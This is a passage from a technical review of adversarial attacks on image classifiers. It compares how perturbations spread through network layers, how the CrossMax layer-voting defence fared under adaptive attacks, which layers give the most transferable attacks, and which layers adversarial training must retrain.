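Fort describes the same result in a workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*. *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*, an early write-up of experiments on a different kind of model, offers some support. It used probes for simple concepts such as colour on classifiers built from the image-and-text model CLIP, and the attack changed the probes' outputs only in later layers. Ganeshan and colleagues' feature inversions, which recovered much of the clean image from a PGD example, also offer some support.

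The sudden collapse in accuracy can come from a disturbance that grows gradually. Suppose that a perturbation pushes the first layer's activations 0.01 towards the wrong class and that this push grows by 10% at each following layer. If each probe fails only when the push exceeds 1, the first 49 probes give the right answer and the 50th is the first to fail. This steady growth resembles that of the average deviation Steinberg and Munro measured. A layer can therefore be disturbed while its probe is still correct, because the disturbance hasn't yet overcome that probe's margin.

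### Attacks on one probe, read at every layer

Fort and Lakshminarayanan next attacked the probes themselves. For each targeted layer they computed 512 perturbations with the same budget of 8/255, and then read the class from every other layer. They show the effect in detail for layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53, counting from zero. Accuracy at the targeted layer fell to 0% each time. The effect elsewhere followed a rough three-way split:

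| Targeted layer | Early probes | Middle probes | Late probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Fooled, 0% at the target | Little effect | Little effect |
| Middle | Little effect | Fooled, 0% at the target | Little effect |
| Late | Little effect | Little effect | Fooled, 0% at the target |

The three groups don't seem to match ResNet-152's four stages, because the third stage contains 36 of the 50 blocks and takes up most of the middle region and part of the late one.

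An attack on a late layer might spare the early ones because the disturbance can be small at first. More surprisingly, an attack on an early layer might spare the later ones, because it can hide the class from one probe while leaving it available to the blocks that follow.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, both equal to 1 on the clean image. The layer's probe computes the score a + 0.2b, while the later blocks compute 0.2a + b, and a positive score means the right class. The attacker sees only the probe and moves the activations to (−1, 1). The probe's score drops from 1.2 to −0.8, so the probe misclassifies the image, but the later blocks' score is 0.8, so the network still classifies it correctly.

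### Why the two experiments disagree

An attack on a middle layer changed the WideResNet's final answer, but attacks on middle layers of the ResNet-152 had little effect on its late probes. One possible reason for the difference is the kind of classifier each group attacked.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes take every activation as a separate input. The third stage of ResNet-152 has 200,704 activations for a 224×224-pixel image, so a ten-class probe there has about two million weights. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained each probe for a single pass over 50,000 images. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument applies fully to such a probe, so a pattern of tiny shifts across many activations can fool it. The network's later blocks may barely respond to that pattern.

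Yu and colleagues' probes take only the average of each channel as input and have a few thousand weights. To fool one, the attacker must change how strongly whole channels respond, and such a change would be more likely to affect later blocks. If this explanation is right, the localised effect in ResNet-152 is partly a property of the probes. The attacks also fooled probes at neighbouring layers, each with its own weights, which is evidence against the explanation. But the shortcuts make the activations of neighbouring blocks similar, so their probes may have learned similar weights.

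The networks also differ. WideResNet-32-10 was trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, and only about 14 convolutional layers follow the attacked one. ResNet-152 learned its features from ImageNet and has far more layers after its midpoint that could undo the damage. The figure captions in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's paper suggest that only the linear classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, in which case the network's prediction is the last classifier's prediction. Training both kinds of classifier on the same network and attacking each would show which difference matters, and would take little compute.

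Yu and colleagues' stronger results came from defended networks, so they don't contradict the ResNet-152 experiment. The defences changed how the output responds to perturbations, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan used no defence when they measured how attacks spread between layers.

### From disagreeing layers to a defence

If an attack on the output leaves most hidden layers correct, a network might resist attacks by letting its layers vote. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built such a defence out of two parts. First, the network receives each image at four resolutions at once, from 32×32 down to 4×4 pixels, with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. Second, linear classifiers at many layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores:

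1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of its scores, so that every layer's favourite class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the k-th highest of the remaining scores across layers, and choose the class for which this is largest.

The purpose is to stop one badly fooled layer from deciding the result. Suppose that two layers score "dog" and "car" as (4, 1) and (3, 1), while a third, under attack, gives (0, 9). The averages are 2.3 for dog and 3.7 for car, so a plain average gives the wrong answer. Step 1 turns the scores into (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−9, 0). Step 2 changes nothing here. The second-highest scores are then 0 for dog and −2 for car, and the answer is dog. (The defence itself uses the third-highest score, from many more layers.)

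Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-152 with only the multi-resolution input had 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 25% on CIFAR-100. Adding the vote among layers raised this to 53% and 46%. Combining three such networks gave 72% and 48% without adversarial training. At the time, the best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench reached 74% and 43%.

The vote did much less without the multi-resolution input. On a ResNet-152, it preserved some accuracy for budgets up to 5/255, while the last layer alone lost all accuracy at around 3/255. Even in this first evaluation, the disagreement between layers was not enough to protect an ordinary network at the standard budget.

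### Adaptive attacks on the defence

AutoAttack is a fixed suite of attacks, so a defence can withstand it without being robust. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, 2024) reported that adaptive attacks reduced the defence's accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

Those figures were wrong. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to the way the attack restarted. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, measured from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. In Fort's replication, the total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, enough to obscure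 the original image with noise.

The attackers acknowledged the mistake and joined a second group that had tested the defence independently. In their corrected report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) kept the perturbations within 8/255 and still broke most of the defence. The table gives the defence's accuracy, in per cent, on 100 test images from each dataset as they strengthened the attack step by step.

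| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| … computed on a version that averages the layers' scores | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| … averaging the gradient over the random changes to the input | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| … with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

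The attack's largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbation. CrossMax takes one layer's score for each class, and the chosen layer changes as the image changes, so the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the next step. The random changes to the input make the gradient even less reliable. Damaging perturbations exist, but the gradient doesn't lead to them, which researchers call gradient masking. With the plain average, PGD finds perturbations that also fool the full defence.

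A standard check would have revealed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the defended network's final layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example near it, then ran the original evaluation on the retrained network. The evaluation found the adversarial example in only 60% of cases.

Fort accepts that the defence has some weakness, but puts its accuracy on CIFAR-100 at over 20% under attacks that stay within the budget. This figure is preliminary and comes from a stronger version of the defence, with classifiers at all 54 layers, so it doesn't contradict the 13.6%. Both figures are far below the 43% accuracy of the best adversarially trained network in the original comparison.

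Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. When a lecture audience chose classes for two perturbed images from a short list, most took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the network had. Two images and a short list are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked like anything recognisable. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a network is robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret, but this defence now looks like a counterexample.

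### What survives of the layer result

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence but did not repeat the experiments that had inspired it, so the finding that an ordinary attack on ResNet-152 leaves most probes correct still stands. Gradient masking probably does not explain this finding, because those experiments used neither CrossMax nor the multi-resolution input, and each attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the layer it targeted.

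But the finding concerns only attackers who target a single layer. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the averaged version of the defence, they were in effect attacking the classifiers of many layers at once. Their success shows that, on most images, one perturbation of at most 8/255 can mislead enough of these classifiers to change the vote. Such an attack needs no new technique, because the Feature Disruptive Attack and the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack already combined losses from several layers for other purposes.

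The same objection applies to Fort and Lakshminarayanan's more modest proposal to detect tampered images by checking whether the hidden probes disagree with the output. The check might catch attackers who don't know about it, but an attacker who does could add the probes to the attack's loss.

*Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Wien, also found that voting among layers helps but isn't enough. Jabary trained versions of the ResNet-152 defence with and without adversarial training and with and without noise. The attacks included PGD, coloured geometric patterns laid over the image, and single gradient steps against seven separate layers between 20 and 52, against layers 20, 30 and 35 together, and against the whole ensemble. In the harder tests, the ensemble was consistently more accurate than the last layer alone, but Jabary concludes that robustness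 without the drawbacks of adversarial training is not yet achievable. The experiments cover only CIFAR-10, because the defence needs GPUs with at least 80 GB of memory, and Jabary warns that this dataset is too easy to be representative.

### The most exposed depth on each read-out

Attacks on late layers do the most damage to the network's final answer. In ResNet-152, only attacks on late layers had much effect on the late probes. The label-free attack of Ghose and colleagues did more damage to ResNet-50 when the attacker had access to deeper blocks. In most of the defended networks that Yu and colleagues tested, attacks were strongest when they used the penultimate block alongside the output loss.

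This ranking is partly expected for any network, because the fewer blocks remain after the targeted layer, the fewer chances the network has to cancel the disturbance. The defended networks are more informative, because in them a hidden layer could be a better target than the output. The penultimate block is probably a good target because it is close enough to the output for most of the damage to carry over, while its gradient is less affected by whatever the defence did to the output loss. The network whose weakest point is six blocks from the end shows that the best depth to attack can also depend on the defence.

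On ResNet-152, every attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of the targeted layer's own probe to 0%, so this budget is too large to rank the layers. The size of each drop reflects only the probe's accuracy on clean images. A fairer comparison would find, for each layer, the smallest budget that makes its probe fail on half of the images it normally gets right. The result would still depend on the type of probe, since one with millions of weights is probably easier to fool than one that uses only channel averages.

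## Transfer to other networks, by depth of the targeted layer

Attacks on late layers do the most damage to the source model, but attacks on somewhat earlier layers transfer best to other networks. In residual source models, the best layer for transfer is usually about three-quarters of the way through. Researchers find it with a layer sweep, in which they compute perturbations at each layer of the source model in turn, with a fixed budget and number of steps, and test each set of images on the victim models. The best layer varies with the attack, the training data and the definition of success, so three-quarters is only a starting point.

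### Sweeps on residual networks

Huang and colleagues applied the Intermediate Level Attack to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 4/255. They targeted seven points: the first convolution, the normalisation after it, the end of each of the four stages, and the final linear layer. The attack transferred better than an ordinary iterative attack from every intermediate point, and best from the end of stage 3, after six of the eight blocks. Perturbations computed there lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary attack. The same point was best for the other two victim models, and also when the source model was SENet-18, a residual network that learns to rescale its channels. They didn't test points inside the stages, so the best point in ResNet-18 could be one block earlier or later.

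The best layer for attacking ResNet-18, the source model, was later than the best layer for transfer. In Huang and colleagues' full results, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 7.6% when the attack targeted the end of stage 3 and to 1.8% when it targeted the end of stage 4. An attacker who chose the layer that most reduced the source model's accuracy would therefore choose one too late for the best transfer.

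Li and colleagues targeted each block of ResNet-50 in turn on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and three victim models. They label each block by its stage and its position in that stage, so "3-1" is the first block of stage 3 and the eighth of 16 overall. Their own 2020 attack and the Intermediate Level Attack both worked best at the same block. Even targeting the worst block gave better transfer than attacking the output.

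Inkawhich and colleagues tested the Feature Distribution Attack on layers of ResNet-50 from the start of stage 2 to the class scores, with a budget of 16/255 and ten target classes. Transfer peaked at the fifth of the six blocks in stage 3, the 12th of 16 overall. When aimed at that block, the version of the attack with a distance term made DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 predict the attacker's chosen class on an average of 18% of images. Targeting the same block also worked well in a separate test with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, where any wrong label counted as a success.

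### Peaks on a common scale

To compare depth across architectures, the table lists the number of blocks (or convolutional layers, in VGG-19) up to and including the best layer. DenseNet-121 has 58 small units instead of residual blocks, in four groups of 6, 12, 24 and 16. Each unit receives the outputs of earlier units concatenated rather than added together.

| Source model | Training data | Attack | Budget | Best layer | Depth |
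|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Intermediate Level Attack | 4/255 | End of stage 3 | 75% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Feature Distribution Attack | 16/255 | Stage 3, block 5 | 75% |
| ResNet-50 | 15 broad classes | Feature Distribution Attack | 16/255 | Stage 4, block 1 | 88% |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | Intermediate Level Attack | 4/255 | After group 3 | 72% |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | Activation Attack | 18/255 | End of group 4 | 100% |
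| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | Activation Attack | 18/255 | End of group 2 | 31% |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | Feature Distribution Attack | 16/255 | End of group 3 | 72% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | Activation Attack | 18/255 | 9th of 16 convolutions | 56% |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | Feature Distribution Attack | 16/255 | 14th of 16 convolutions | 88% |

The peak is at a fairly similar depth in the residual networks, but the table includes only three, and two are versions of ResNet-50. For DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, the peak shifted from 31% of the way through the network with the Activation Attack, which moves the activations towards those of a single image, to 72% with the Feature Distribution Attack, which uses a classifier trained on many images.

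Much of this difference probably comes from how the sweeps defined success. In their 2019 sweep, Inkawhich and colleagues judged the Activation Attack on ImageNet mainly by errors of any kind, because it hardly ever produced the target class on the victim model. The later sweep looked for the layer where attacks most often produced the target class, and found that attacks on early layers caused many errors without producing it. An attacker who doesn't need a particular wrong class can therefore target an earlier layer.

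Some networks don't have a single clear peak. With GoogLeNet as the source model, the Intermediate Level Attack lowered the accuracy of the victim, ResNet-18, to 32.7% when it targeted a layer after the second of GoogLeNet's nine modules, and almost as far, to 34.0%, when it targeted a layer after the eighth.

Inception-v3 is another network without residual blocks. In Luo and colleagues' 2025 sweep of SAFER on this source model, success rises and then falls with depth. But Huang and colleagues attacked the same network at one of its first few convolutions, before any of its main modules, with a budget of about 15/255. This reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 15.2%, while an attack that disturbs all layers at once reduced it to 36.3%. The best layer to target may therefore depend on the attack, even when the source network is the same.

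The best layer to target depends on the attack as well as the network. When Huang and colleagues took the Intermediate Level Attack's guide from a single gradient step instead of an iterative attack, the best layer of ResNet-18 was the final linear layer when the victim was SENet-18, the end of stage 4 for DenseNet-121, and the end of stage 3 for GoogLeNet. The differences between these layers were small, at most 1.3 percentage points.

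All these source models are convolutional, so the sweeps are weak evidence about transformers. A standard vision transformer keeps the same resolution and the same number of activations per position throughout, so it has no stages that correspond to those of ResNet-50. The layer where an attack does the most damage to a transformer also may not be the best one to target for transfer, since these were two different layers in ResNet-18.

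### Choosing a layer without access to the victim

A sweep needs a victim model to test on, and a real attacker may not have access to the intended one. Huang and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the source model. For each layer l, they run the Intermediate Level Attack on that layer and call the resulting perturbation d_l. They then compare it with the original adversarial example x′ at every layer k of the network:

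$$D_l(k) = \frac{\|h_k(x+d_l)-h_k(x)\|_2}{\|h_k(x')-h_k(x)\|_2}$$

This ratio, which they call the disturbance, is 2 if the new perturbation moves layer k twice as far as the original one did. Plotting it against k gives one curve for each targeted layer. The rule is to choose the latest targeted layer whose curve has a peak. For example, if an attack moves the targeted layer twice as far as the original perturbation did but the neighbouring layers only 1.5 times as far, its curve has a peak and the layer is a candidate.

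Huang and colleagues reason that a peak shows the layer can be pushed further than the ordinary attack pushed it. If the ordinary attack had already found the best perturbation for that layer, little would be left to gain. Among the layers that can be pushed further, they prefer the latest because the boundary between right and wrong labels is closer to flat there, which suits an attack that pushes in one fixed direction.

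With iterative guides, the rule picked the best of the tested layers in ResNet-18, SENet-18 and DenseNet-121. It did less well on GoogLeNet, where it picked the layer after the eighth module. With a guide from the Carlini–Wagner attack, attacking that layer left DenseNet-121 with 58.3% accuracy, while attacking the layer just before it left 51.0%. The percentages in this part of the experiment fit a test set of 96 images, so the gap may be only seven images. The rule also requires some judgement, since the attacker must decide which bumps in a curve count as peaks.

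Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, in *Supplemental Material*, to the 2019 paper, tried choosing the layer from other properties of the source model. They looked for layers that met three conditions:

1. The activations of different classes are well separated.
2. Attacks on the layer move images a long way along the two directions in which clean images vary most.
3. The same attacks move images only a short way in total.

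They tested this on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. In DenseNet-121, several layers near the end met the conditions, and they chose one 86% of the way through. With a budget of about 18/255, the Activation Attack from that layer made ResNet-50 predict the target class on 83.0% of images, compared with 73.3% for the best output-based attack. In MobileNetV2, a small network with residual blocks, they found two promising neighbouring layers. Attacks from either layer gave an error rate of 83.8% on ResNet-50, while the best output-based attack gave 67.5%. They didn't test the remaining layers, so the chosen ones may not be the best. Applying the conditions also requires a lot of judgement from the attacker.

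The simplest alternative is to test the source model's layers against a stand-in victim and reuse the best layer against other victims. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, chose layers of ResNet-50 by testing on DenseNet-121, then used the same layers against VGG-16, ResNet-152 and MobileNetV2. This works if the curves have the same shape for different victims, as they did in both earlier sweeps by Inkawhich and colleagues. The main exceptions are the small differences between victims that Huang and colleagues found. The stand-in must also do a similar task. When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on 15 broad classes, such as "bird" and "fish", they had to search again, and the best layer moved from stage 3 to stage 4.

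### Do early layers carry too little class information?

The usual explanation for the peak is that early layers don't yet represent classes well enough to guide an attack, while late layers are too specific to the source model. In their paper on the Feature Distribution Attack, Inkawhich and colleagues describe a transition from features that suit the task to features that suit one particular network, and propose that attacks transfer best from the layer where this transition begins.

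To test the idea, they used their attack's auxiliary classifiers to measure how much a perturbation raised the probability of the target class at each layer of the source and victim models. They called this increase disruption. Attacks on the earliest layers caused a lot of disruption there but less in deeper layers. If an attack makes the early activations for an image of an owl resemble those for a fire engine, the network may still not label the image a fire engine.

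The same attacks still caused many errors. A perturbation aimed at an early layer evidently grows as it passes through the network, but not towards the chosen class. This supports the first part of the explanation when the attacker wants a particular label, but it doesn't show that early layers are poor targets when any wrong label will do.

Huang and colleagues estimated the ideal direction for transfer by finding a perturbation that fooled all four of their CIFAR-10 networks. They then compared how this perturbation and an ordinary attack changed each layer of ResNet-18. The angle between the two changes shrank with depth, so an ordinary adversarial example is a better guide to transfer at late layers than at early ones.

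Using the perturbation that fooled all four networks as the guide improved transfer a great deal from early layers but only a little from late ones. Part of the weakness of early layers in the standard sweep must therefore come from the guide and not from the layers themselves. The test isn't fully independent, because the networks that supplied the better guide were also the victims.

### Class separability by layer

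If class information were the main limit on transfer, attacks should transfer best from layers where the classes are furthest apart. Inkawhich and colleagues (2019) measured the average angle between the activations of two images from the same class, and between those of two images from different classes. A large gap between the two averages means the classes form distinct clusters.

On CIFAR-10, the classes became well separated late in DenseNet-121 and earlier in VGG-19. The best layer for the Activation Attack was also later in DenseNet-121 (100% of the depth) than in VGG-19 (56%). But the layer that separated the classes most wasn't always the best one to attack. On ImageNet, none of the examined layers in DenseNet-121 separated the classes well, yet attacks on some layers still caused far more errors than attacks on others. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

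Their later paper measures separability by how hard it is to change a layer's predicted class. Starting from a clean image, they took very small attack steps until the auxiliary classifier for a chosen class was 99.9% certain. Separability is the average number of steps needed to reach other classes minus the average number needed to reach the image's own class. For example, if a layer takes 60 steps on average to reach other classes and 10 to reach the image's own class, its separability is 50.

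Every tested layer of all three ImageNet networks had some separability, even those near the input. VGG-19 had much less than ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121, and was also the worst source model. Attacks on its best layer produced the target class on only 2.3% of images, compared with 18% for ResNet-50 and 34% for DenseNet-121. Separability may therefore help explain why some source models are better than others, but with only three networks the pattern could be a coincidence, and the architectures differ in many other ways.

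Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that the best layers to target separate the classes well without agreeing too closely with the source model's output. Good separation does seem to help, but separation alone doesn't explain why transfer gets worse after the peak.

In the two comparisons where the architecture and attack stayed the same, the peak came later for the network with fewer classes. For the Activation Attack on DenseNet-121, it was at 100% of the depth for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 31% for ImageNet, which has 1,000. For the Feature Distribution Attack on ResNet-50, it was at 88% for 15 classes and 75% for 1,000. The second comparison is less clean because the search on the 15-class network may have included the output loss. One might expect the opposite pattern, since a network with fewer classes to tell apart could form useful class representations earlier. Perhaps the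 late layers of a network with few classes remain similar to those of other networks, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

### Are late layers specific to one model?

Attacks on the output seem to exploit peculiarities of the source model. When Inkawhich and colleagues attacked the output of ResNet-50 with momentum, the target class became much more probable only in that network's last few layers, and hardly more probable anywhere in DenseNet-121. Attacks on the best hidden layer raised the target class's probability in the middle layers of both networks. The ResNet-50 result for the output attack resembles Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that an output-based attack leaves most probes in ResNet-152 correct.

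The paper on the Feature Distribution Attack also compares the class probabilities from each layer's auxiliary classifiers with those from the whole network, using 500 images. Agreement was low at early layers and rose steeply just after the layer where attacks transferred best. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that attacks on later layers begin to overfit to the source architecture.

The classifiers at late layers may agree with the source model's output because both are accurate, so their agreement doesn't show that late layers are specific to that model. If two networks each label 95% of the images correctly, they must give the same correct label to at least 90% of them. A better test would also compare the classifiers with the outputs of several victim models. If late layers are specific to the source model, their agreement with it should rise with depth while their agreement with the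 victims levels off.

Huang and colleagues explain the drop by the shape of the boundary between right and wrong labels. Their attack pushes the activations in one fixed direction, which treats this boundary as flat at the targeted layer. The approximation becomes more accurate for the source model towards its last layers, because fewer nonlinearities remain. But transfer depends on the boundary that many different networks would share. At the last layers, that boundary may be less flat than the source model's own, in which case following the source model too closely would hurt transfer.

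Huang and colleagues tested this by adding three linear layers near the end of ResNet-18, with nonlinearities between them in one version and none in the other. As they expected, transfer fell less steeply in the last layers of the version with nonlinearities. But it was worse at earlier layers, so the nonlinearities affected more than the end of the network. They claim only that extreme linearity in the last layers is associated with poor transfer.

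### Attacking several depths at once

If late layers contained only model-specific information, adding the output to a hidden-layer attack should make it transfer less well. Inkawhich and colleagues tested this with the Feature Distribution Attack. Their search started with the 12th block of ResNet-50 and repeatedly added whichever layer improved the attack most, beginning with the 7th and 9th blocks. They then added the cross-entropy loss of the output and ran 75,000 attacks on each victim network, with perturbations limited to 16/255.

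| Layers attacked in ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121: error | DenseNet-121: target | VGG-16: target | ResNet-152: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only, with momentum | 44.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| One hidden layer | 90.3 | 19.4 | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Five hidden layers | 94.2 | 38.6 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| One hidden layer and output | 84.4 | 40.3 | 24.9 | 42.3 |
| Five hidden layers and output | 90.9 | 57.9 | 43.5 | 51.6 |

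Targeting the output alone worked very poorly, but adding the output loss to an attack on one hidden layer roughly doubled the target success rate on all three victims. Late layers must therefore contain information that also helps on other networks. Without the output loss, the probability of the target class rose in the middle layers and then dropped sharply in the last few, in both the source and victim models. Adding the output loss largely corrected this. It also slightly reduced the total number of errors, so it mainly helps attackers who want a particular label.

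The combination probably works because many different perturbations can make the source model's output wrong, some by exploiting only its last layers. Requiring the hidden layers to resemble the target class as well rules out many of these. In almost all comparisons, the five-layer attacks on ResNet-50 also beat output-based attacks on as many as five source models at once, which suggests that using several depths reduces overfitting to one network.

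The output loss stopped helping when the victim had a different set of classes. Inkawhich and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested them on two DenseNet-121 models, each trained on only 15 broad classes. Attacking five hidden layers produced the target class for 45.5% of images on both victims. Adding the output loss reduced this to 36.3% and 37.5%. The researchers suggest that the boundaries between classes were too different for the output to be useful.

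Training on different images didn't have this effect. In another test, the source and victim had 15 classes each, ten of them shared, and no training images in common. Adding the output loss raised target success from 61.9% to 63.1% in one direction and from 54.0% to 56.2% in the other. Late layers therefore seem at least as specific to a set of classes as to a model. This supports a weaker version of the usual explanation, in which an attack on late layers alone easily overfits to the source model, but those layers are still useful when the victim has the same classes and the attack also constrains earlier layers.

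### Why direct activation edits don't transfer

In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues reported that direct activation edits could fool an image classifier but didn't transfer to other classifiers, while attacks on the input did. This is consistent with the layer sweeps, because a hidden-layer attack changes activations by changing the image, and the victim computes its own activations from that image.

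An edit, by contrast, is specific to the channels of the network the attacker computed it for. Channel 40 may respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another, so adding 0.5 to it can have unrelated effects in the two networks.

The disruption measurements of Inkawhich and colleagues show that the attacks moved the victims' hidden activations towards the target class, even though the attacker never used those activations. The measurements used separate classifiers trained on each victim's activations, so they didn't depend on matching channels between networks. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 raised the target class's probability by up to about 80 percentage points in some of the victims' layers.

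The same edit can have similar effects in two networks if their activations match. In the 2023 experiments on perturbation decay, two VGG-19 networks shared all their layers up to the targeted one, and changes to the activations there raised the loss of both. Most pairs of networks share no layers, so an attacker who wants an attack to transfer has to change the image instead. The failure of edits to transfer between such networks doesn't show which layer of the source model to target when changing the image, because even at the best layer for transfer, an edit would be specific to the source model's channels.

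## Which layers must be retrained to resist attacks

Experiments on defence suggest that mainly the early layers must be retrained, even though attacks on late layers do the most damage to a network's output. On small images, retraining only the late layers of a residual network to resist attacks adds little robustness. On ImageNet, retraining the middle layers also matters a great deal.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, normally changes every layer, so it doesn't show which layers needed to change. To find out, researchers retrain some layers, freeze the rest, and then attack the finished network's output.

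This tests how much a layer's weights matter for accuracy under attack, not how easily an attacker can disturb that layer. An early layer might matter because it is unusually fragile, or only because its position lets it weaken a perturbation before it reaches later layers.

### Retraining on one side of a cut-off

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided VGG and residual networks into six modules. In a residual network, these are the first convolution, the four stages and the final linear layer. They trained a whole network, chose a cut-off between two modules, reset the weights on one side of it, and retrained only that side. There were four settings:

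- Start with a network trained on clean images and retrain the early modules on attacked images.
- Start with the same network and retrain the late modules on attacked images.
- Start with an adversarially trained network and retrain the early modules on clean images.
- Start with the adversarially trained network and retrain the late modules on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two VGG networks resisted a 200-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 only if their early modules had been trained on attacked images. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy.

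Moving the cut-off one layer at a time in ResNet-18 produced a similar result. The first layer gave the largest gain, and the gains levelled off after seven layers. Siddiqui and Breuel also tried every combination of modules, in case some mixture of early and late ones worked better than a single cut-off, but no combination made up for leaving out the initial modules.

The late modules mattered more on Imagenette, a set of 224×224-pixel images from ten ImageNet classes. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that objects fill more of these images, so the network needs layers that respond to larger areas. The training settings were the same as for CIFAR-10, so image size is a plausible reason for the difference.

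Siddiqui and Breuel tested only ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet dataset. The useful cut-off was even later there, and stages 2, 3 and 4 also contributed substantially to robustness. They attribute this partly to the initial modules, which may have too few weights to provide robustness on such a large dataset. In a standard ResNet-50, the first convolution and stage 1 together hold less than 1% of the weights, while stage 4 holds almost 60%.

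But the ImageNet experiment also differed in its budget (4/255) and its single-step training attacks, and it retrained without clean images, which made up half of each batch in the other experiments. Any of these differences could have moved the cut-off. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining only the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness, which fits their CIFAR-10 results much better than their ImageNet results.

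### Unfamiliar activations from the first stage onwards

An attack could make an image's activations resemble those of another class, or produce activations that ordinary images never produce. To find out which, Siddiqui and Breuel collected activation vectors from ResNet-50 after each of its four stages. Each vector held the values of all channels at one position, and they sampled 100 vectors from each of 1,000 images. They then plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that similar vectors mostly stay close together.

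The distributions of vectors from clean and attacked images already differed clearly after stage 1 and hardly overlapped after stage 4. In an adversarially trained network, the two distributions were nearly the same at every stage. Two other plotting methods and a second dataset gave similar results.

Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that attacks on ordinary networks work by creating unfamiliar features in the early layers. Plots like theirs can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so they are poor evidence of how large the early difference is. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help test the conclusion, because any unusual change to the pixels might produce unfamiliar features.

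Not every attack has to leave such traces. When Sabour and colleagues perturbed images to match a guide image's activations in CaffeNet, most of the perturbed images had the same nearest neighbours as the guide. The unfamiliar vectors may therefore be typical of attacks on the output, which don't constrain the hidden layers.

### Accuracy at every cut-off

In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) ran the same four kinds of experiment with much finer cut-offs, a method they call partial adversarial training. They trained a residual network with eight blocks and a VGG network with 13 convolutions on CIFAR-10. Under a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the residual network was 48.4% accurate after full adversarial training and 0% after ordinary training.

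The table shows the residual network's percentage accuracy under attack. "Attacked" and "clean" describe the images each part was trained on, and brackets mark the part that Bakiskan and colleagues retrained after freezing the other.

| Early part ends after | Early attacked, late clean (late retrained) | Early attacked, late clean (early retrained) | Early clean, late attacked (late retrained) | Early clean, late attacked (early retrained) |
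|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.0 | 9.3 | 47.1 | 13.9 |
| Stage 1 | 1.4 | 13.6 | 43.1 | 0.2 |
| Stage 2 | 12.5 | 29.8 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| Stage 3 | 29.3 | 45.8 | Failed to learn | 0.1 |
| Stage 4 | 45.1 | 49.1 | Failed to learn | 0.0 |

These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's title. When the first convolution and stage 1 were trained only on clean images and then frozen, adversarial training of the remaining layers still gave 43.1% accuracy, about five points less than full adversarial training. Freezing stage 2 as well reduced accuracy to 17.5%, and when stage 3 was also frozen, the later layers learned nothing. Adversarial training of this network therefore has to include stage 2 but can omit the layers before it.

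Retraining the early layers alone was not sufficient either. When the late layers kept their weights from ordinary training, retraining more of the early layers kept raising accuracy under attack until the retrained part included stage 3. The values of 9.3% and 13.6% mean little, because guessing gives 10% and those two networks were at most 17% accurate even on clean images. Siddiqui and Breuel found that the gains in ResNet-18 levelled off much earlier, after seven layers. The two groups used different training procedures, which may explain the disagreement.

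The VGG network depended more on its first layers. Full adversarial training gave 42.5% accuracy. When the first convolution was frozen after ordinary training and the rest of the network was trained adversarially, accuracy was 41.9%. Accuracy fell to 22.7% with three convolutions frozen, and with four the network failed to learn.

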